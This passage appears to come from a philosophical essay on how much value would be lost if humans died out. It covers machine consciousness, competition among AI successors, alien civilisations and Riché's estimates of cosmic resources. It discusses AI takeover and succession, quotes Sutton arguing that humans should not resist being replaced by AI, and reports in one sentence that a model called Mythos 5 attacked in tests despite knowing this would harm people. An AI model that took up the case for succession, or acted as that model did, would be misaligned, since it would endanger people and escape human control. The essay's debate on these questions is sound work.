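People also complain that the universe is indifferent to them. In *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, Kahane thinks they are objecting to the mismatch between what happens and what is good, since the world works in a way that makes terrible, pointless suffering common. They can't just want something out there to have feelings about us, because a kindly alien civilisation could weep over every child with cancer without making the children any better off.

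The match could be better or worse without anyone being in charge. A universe might do well by luck. It might be shaped by goodness itself, as believers in karma or a loving God suppose. Or its blind laws might happen to favour good things, and Kahane argues that ours do so to some extent. Natural selection has no purpose, yet on Earth it led to consciousness, pleasure, knowledge and love, as well as parasites and starvation.

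Kahane thinks it would be a mistake to wish that the universe weren't indifferent, because there are two ways to imagine such a universe and neither gives people what they want. In one, all the horrors of history still happen, but they serve some higher purpose. For that to be true, it would have to be right to allow slavery and the Holocaust, so anyone who wished for this would be wishing for morality to be reversed.

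In the other, the horrors never happen, but none of us exist either. Everyone alive today had parents who met because history went as it did, wars and plagues included, and our species came out of millions of years of predation and disease. A force that wanted the best possible world would have no reason to steer evolution and history towards us. The victims whose suffering prompted the wish wouldn't be saved, because they would never have been born. Kahane accepts that such a world would be far better than ours, but it wouldn't be better for anyone who has lived, except those whose lives were not worth living. He thinks we should wish instead for smaller changes that would have helped real people, such as an earlier end to slavery.

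How convincing this is depends on why someone wants a better world. A person thinking of a particular dying child has no reason to prefer a universe in which that child never existed. Someone who wants less suffering, no matter whose, has good reason to prefer a universe with less suffering, even though she wouldn't exist in it.

Animals are a harder case for Kahane. He says that for people and animals whose lives weren't worth living, things could usually have gone better in less drastic ways. But nobody existed who could have helped an animal that starved a hundred million years ago. If its life was mostly pain, perhaps only a different kind of universe would have spared it.

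### Where an indifferent universe would go

An indifferent universe has no tendency toward good or evil, just as a fair coin has no tendency to land heads or tails. The universe's indifference therefore doesn't imply that only people keep it from sliding into amorality.

The argument also sounds stronger than it is because it shifts between using "amorality" to mean a lack of moral agents, a lack of value, and a lack of direction. If people died out and there were no other moral agents, the universe would lose moral agency at once rather than gradually. There would still be value as long as some animals could suffer or enjoy themselves. The universe might also still have a direction, since the blind processes that produced creatures like us would continue, though nobody knows whether they would produce anything similar again.

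A better argument for decline is that complex arrangements tend to break down. Waves flatten sandcastles because there are far more ways for sand to form a flat beach than a castle. Living brains are much more complicated than sandcastles, so if nothing protects them, the universe will probably lose them eventually and become valueless. But this decay would end agony as well as joy, so it isn't a tendency towards evil, and on Earth it would probably take about a billion years. People might delay it, but they couldn't prevent it if Clausius was right that the entropy of the universe tends towards a maximum.

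A world with people in it can also get worse, and much faster. There were no factory farms or totalitarian states before humans existed. Bostrom fears a competition in which efficient agents gradually replace everyone who enjoys life, and this could happen only among agents far more capable than animals such as zebras. Ord's locked-in civilisation would have human beings in it, possibly for millions of years, and might still be worth little or nothing.

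Suppose that a future with animals and no people is worth 10 points, and that a future with people is worth 100 if they use their power well and −100 if they use it badly. Human survival would then raise the expected value of the future only if the chance of people using their power well was above 55%. If the animals' future would be mostly suffering, and so worth −10, the chance would only have to be above 45%.

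## What minds that replaced us might be like

If people disappeared, animals might share the universe with other minds. AI systems could carry on without their makers, another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, or a civilisation from elsewhere could settle space that people never reached. How good such a future would be depends on whether these minds felt anything, whether they could act for moral reasons, and what they wanted.

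### Whether a machine could feel anything

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic on the character of its model Claude, thinks machines could probably be conscious in principle. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview from November 2025, he asks us to imagine opening our own heads and finding a computer made of gold. Someone then copies its program onto a silver computer, which behaves in exactly the same way and says it is conscious when asked. Whatever process we use to check that we are conscious also runs in the silver brain, and no step in it tests for gold, so it would be odd to believe the gold brain but not the silver one.

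Human brains may not be computers in this sense. Philosophers often imagine replacing neurons with chips one at a time, but Carlsmith thinks physics may not allow it. For example, the brain may rely on so many properties of ATP, the molecule that gives cells energy, that no other molecule could replace it without changing something else. He thinks people make far too much of this, because it wouldn't follow that only brains can feel. He takes more seriously the objection that a perfect simulation of a brain might simulate pain without feeling it, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet.

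The machines people actually build might also lack whatever matters. Someone who knew nothing about flight could build a machine that looked like a bird, with wings and feathers, but it probably wouldn't fly. Engineers who don't understand consciousness could similarly build a machine that talks like a person but isn't conscious. But consciousness may have evolved because it helped our ancestors solve some problem, and developers train AI systems on many similar problems. Training might produce the same solution, or it might produce a different one, just as bats evolved to fly without feathers.

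There may be no hidden fact about whether a machine is conscious. Once we had listed everything it could do, calling it conscious might just be a choice about how to use the word. In the same way, it hardly matters whether biologists call a virus alive once they have said that it copies itself but has no metabolism of its own. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe about consciousness, because it seems to leave out the fact that he is looking out of his own eyes. The choice would also be awkward, since many people want to care about whatever is conscious and would have to decide what they meant by that.

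A mistake could affect an enormous number of minds. Carlsmith roughly estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Training the Grok 4 model took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take a brain about 16,000 years. Half a million such training runs a year would match the computation done by the brains of all 8 billion people. If computation produced as much experience in machines as in brains, most experience might one day be digital, whether or not people were still around.

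### What competition would leave

Unlimited competition would at least leave the world full of clever machines. Carlsmith warns against picturing the winners as grey slime. Anything that wanted to take over galaxies would need excellent spaceships and a deep understanding of physics, so the winners would be what he calls "godlike minds", unlike locusts, which strip a field without planning for the next one, or a cancer, which kills the body it lives in. He isn't much comforted by the thought of a universe full of very detailed machines. He would be more interested in whether the minds running them mattered for their own sake, and would look for comfort there.

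Minds that replaced us might be conscious because they were competent. A mind that makes plans has to keep track of the world, its own place in it and its own thoughts. If that is all it takes to be conscious, any serious competitor would be conscious.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks consciousness is more likely to be an accident of our evolution. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, a 2022 essay that Rob Bensinger helped to write, he imagines a machine that takes random actions and then resets time, over and over, until the world is full of paperclips. It would get past every obstacle and rival without thinking. But it can do this only because it has unlimited attempts. Real competitors would have to think, and the example doesn't show whether their kind of thinking would make them conscious.

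Soares has a better argument against judging minds by their behaviour. Suppose the morally important part of a sneeze is silently saying "I sneezed" to oneself afterwards. A dog sneezes for the same reasons we do, but that is no evidence that it says anything to itself afterwards. Similarly, an alien could pull away from a fire for the same reasons a person does, but lack the further reaction that makes burns matter.

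Competition would remove consciousness only if minds could think just as well without it and saved something by losing it. If consciousness is just a certain kind of self-knowledge, a mind that lost one would lose the other. If it is a by-product that uses no extra energy, removing it gains nothing. But suppose engineers can build two minds that work equally well, and the conscious one grows 1% more slowly because it needs more power. As in the earlier example of two growing groups, that small disadvantage would eventually leave the conscious minds with almost nothing. Carlsmith compares this to a company that gives its staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive, and then finds workers who need none. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers also end up unconscious, but because their minds break up into parts.

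Pleasure seems less likely than consciousness to survive competition, and Carlsmith is less hopeful about it. Competitors would presumably want things, and pleasure might come with getting them, but a chess program pursues checkmate without, as far as anyone can tell, enjoying it. If feelings did survive, competition would favour the useful ones, whether or not they were pleasant. A mind that was never satisfied for long might work harder than a contented one. Carlsmith suggests that such a world might be like nature today, which some people love and others think contains far too much suffering.

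Minds that replaced us might design things well without making them beautiful. Some people hope beauty would survive because they think it is just good design, and a gazelle fits that view. Carlsmith replies that missiles aren't that beautiful. Warehouses also do their job very well, but few people find them beautiful.

Minds that cooperate would probably do better, because settling a galaxy is too big a job for a civilization whose parts work against each other. But Carlsmith doubts that their cooperation would extend to the weak, who, like Hume's powerless creatures, would have nothing to offer. Cooperation also may not involve friendship, since ants cooperate very well and presumably without it.

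A competitive world might also be more varied than people fear. A universe of paperclips seems dreadful partly because it is all the same, whereas competitors might keep changing in response to each other, like species in a rainforest. Even a single system that conquered everything would need mines, telescopes and weapons, all made of different parts. But a winner that copied itself perfectly and had no rivals left might stop changing. And if none of the machines could feel anything, their variety might have no more value than the unseen mountains in Moore's thought experiment.

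Carlsmith thinks competition could stop such clever minds from working out what is good and wanting it, even if there are moral truths and knowing them gives everyone some motive to act on them. At present, getting mathematics right helps people build better machines, so competition favours the truth. But if being wrong about some branch of mathematics made people more powerful, enough selection might produce minds that were brilliant at everything else and had a blind spot there, or that knew the right answer and were too weak-willed to use it. Ethics could be like this wherever kindness made a mind less competitive. If competition ended early enough, though, the winner might keep some of its conscience.

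### Those who would welcome successors

Some people think we should be glad to be succeeded by more capable minds. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that we "should not resist succession" by AI. He has also asked, "why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" In a 2025 interview, he argued that succession is inevitable because nobody can impose a single plan on the world, researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said we could choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

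Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, that is no reason to welcome it. We don't usually give people power just because they are the smartest, since we also want to know what they would do with it. Parents would likewise take little comfort in a child's brilliance if the child became a murderer.

Others trust the process of competition because it produced us. Carlsmith replies with a story about three fish. A small fish creates a bigger one, which eats it and then has to decide whether to create a still bigger fish. This middle fish can be glad that the process produced middle-sized fish and still want it to stop there. Someone might call this selfish and say that the biggest fish could have the best life of all. That may be true, but then the reason to welcome the biggest fish is that its life would be good, rather than that it is bigger.

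Carlsmith expects the best futures to involve very deep changes to people, possibly to our biology as well as our morals, which he considers incoherent and badly applied. But he doesn't think this makes every change good.

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who writes about AI, also wants more than capability. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers. He compares life to a flame and each species to a torch that carries it for a while.

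Competition would produce minds that kept developing new powers whether or not anyone wanted that, so the moral part of Faggella's standard is mostly the requirement that a successor be conscious. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness yet, so anyone who applied the standard strictly would have to reject every candidate. A conscious successor could also still be cruel or miserable.

Soares also hopes for strange successors, including friends made of silicon and children whose goals would baffle him. But he expects that if people failed to set a superintelligence's aims properly, it would leave a "valueless wasteland". He puts the odds at nine to one that its future would contain little or no consciousness, and thinks that even a conscious one would be nothing special. He gives a random alien civilisation that had kept control of its own AI about a 46% chance of a future at least as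 good as one full of fairly happy people from 2022, and about a 5% chance of one worse than nothing. He calls all these numbers very rough.

He is more hopeful about aliens because they would have evolved, as we did, and so might care about some of the same things. AI models trained on human writing may have more in common with us than he allowed. They can give moral reasons, but Mythos 5 attacked in tests even when it could say that this would harm real people. A machine might also act for moral reasons without feeling anything. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith points out that laws about property and voting exist partly to help agents with conflicting interests live together, so they might include unconscious AIs too.

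All these judgements use human standards, which might seem unfair to the successors. Soares accepts that his own standard is human, but says it doesn't value only humans. He imagines trading with ant-people who would happily kill us and lay eggs in our corpses, and being fond of them anyway. If they were about to wipe out a weaker species, he would bargain for that species' rights, and the ant-people's indifference to it wouldn't make him care any less.

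### Another species on Earth

A species that evolved on Earth after us would probably be less alien. If its ancestors were mammals or birds, which almost certainly feel pain, it would very likely be conscious. If it could also discuss its aims and change them, it could act for moral reasons.

It is harder to guess whether a civilisation that replaced ours would be kind. Maxime Riché, who wrote a series of essays about alien civilisations in 2025, quotes several earlier views in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, including one from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. Tomasik thought that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation than ours, and chimpanzees or killer whales a much less compassionate one. On balance he expected our replacements to be less compassionate, because people value compassion a lot and a random species would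 probably care more about something else. Someone suggested to him that any species that reached space would first have had to learn to cooperate. He replied that it could have done so through dictatorship or fierce loyalty to its own group.

If humans died out, another technological species would have plenty of time to evolve before the Sun made Earth too hot. MacAskill has said that 90% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that one would. That seems high to me, since complex animals have existed for more than 500 million years and only one species has ever built a radio.

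If the new species started a hundred million years late, it would lose only about 2% of the reachable universe, at the rate Christiano estimated. A bigger problem is that whatever killed us might still be here. Long after a pandemic, a new species could have the planet to itself, but after an AI takeover it would have to share the planet with the AI.

### What aliens might care about

We know even less about aliens, because we have never met any. Soares puts the chance that many technologically advanced species are conscious at between a quarter and a third, and the chance that his thinking about this is badly mistaken at about one in four. He guesses that the most common kind of alien isn't conscious but still builds something we would be glad existed, with a strange culture and a fascinating history. Sidgwick would probably have asked who would find that history fascinating if the aliens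 aren't conscious, and Soares's answer is that we might, if we met them.

Human kindness may come from an unusual combination of circumstances. Soares suggests that our ancestors needed help from people outside their families but couldn't calculate exactly whom they would benefit from helping. They then advanced too quickly for natural selection to remove the extra kindness. A species that evolved more slowly or calculated better might help only those who could help it in return. He guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly, and would kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller number would be friendly.

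Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, has a lower opinion of people. He accepts that humans have extended their concern to strangers and some animals, but weighs this against genocide, factory farming and an unusual readiness for planned aggression. He points out that aliens with aims unrelated to ours would tend to create less of what we value, but also less of what we think is terrible. Beings that didn't care about pain, for example, would have no reason to torture anyone for its own sake.

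Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, prefer human descendants for a different reason. What we would value after careful thought probably depends partly on human brains and culture, so it should overlap more with our descendants' values than with those of unrelated minds. This is a good argument if there is no moral truth beyond what people would endorse, but it is weaker if there is one that any careful mind could find, because then it matters less who comes after us.

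### Whether others would fill the space

If we die out and nobody else settles our part of the universe, most of it will stay empty. If others would settle it anyway, our extinction would change only who used it, and perhaps how well. Let s be the share of our future resources that others would end up using, and r the value they would create with each unit compared with what we would create. The fraction of our future's value lost through extinction is then 1 − sr. If s is 0.8 and the others would do as well as us, the loss is 20%. If they would do half as well, it is 60%. If they would do one and a half times as well, extinction would produce a gain equal to 20% of the value of our future. If they would fill the space with misery, r would be negative, and the loss would be greater than the whole value of our future.

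Riché estimates in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* that other civilizations would use 84% of our cosmic resources if we went extinct, or 64% on more cautious assumptions. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, he multiplies the 84% by a guess that they would create 90% as much value with those resources as we would. The result is about 75%, so preventing extinction would be worth about a quarter as much as if nobody replaced us.

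The 84% depends on a disputed theory about how to make decisions. Under causal decision theory, we consider only what our choices cause. Our choices would make the most difference if we were alone in the universe, so that possibility matters most. Riché accepts that on this theory others would not replace most of what we lost. Under evidential decision theory, we also consider what our choices are evidence of elsewhere. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us, they will choose as we do. There would be more copies in universes where civilisations are common, so Riché's calculation gives more weight to those universes, where somebody else would use whatever we left.

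Nobody knows how common civilisations are. One argument that they are common is that we seem to have appeared quite early in the universe's history. If expanding civilisations take everything they reach, new species can evolve only in places those civilisations haven't reached yet. Everyone in a crowded universe should therefore find themselves early, whereas in an empty one we could have appeared at any time. Soares considers this weak to moderate evidence for aliens, and thinks the nearest are probably more than 100 million light-years away. Ord thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we could affect.

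Riché's guess about value is even more speculative. He argues that civilisations reach space only after a series of contests between forms of life, species, countries, companies and finally the few people who shape the first superintelligence. Each contest narrows the range of possible winners, so the aliens who mattered most might be more like us than the aliens in science fiction are. But these contests mostly reward speed and organisation, so winners who were equally ambitious could still treat suffering very differently.

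He also argues that we can't tell whether aliens would do better or worse than us. That may be a sensible reason to expect them to do as well as us on average, but it doesn't mean the two futures would be similar. The average would be the same if aliens were equally likely to create twice as much value as us or none at all.

One reader objected that he had some influence over what people did in the future and none over aliens. Riché replied that he was comparing how much value each would create on average, not how much anyone could change it. That is fair, but the reader's point still matters. If people could double the expected value of the human future, aliens would create only 45% as much, and extinction would lose about 62% of the value of our future instead of about a quarter.

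On Riché's figures, an AI with worthless aims also looks worse than extinction. If people died out and left no such AI behind, other civilisations would recover about three-quarters of the value we would have created. If the AI spread through space first, it would take stars that aliens might have used well. Riché therefore suggests giving early AI systems a desire not to colonise space. People could remove this desire once they were sure they could correct the systems.
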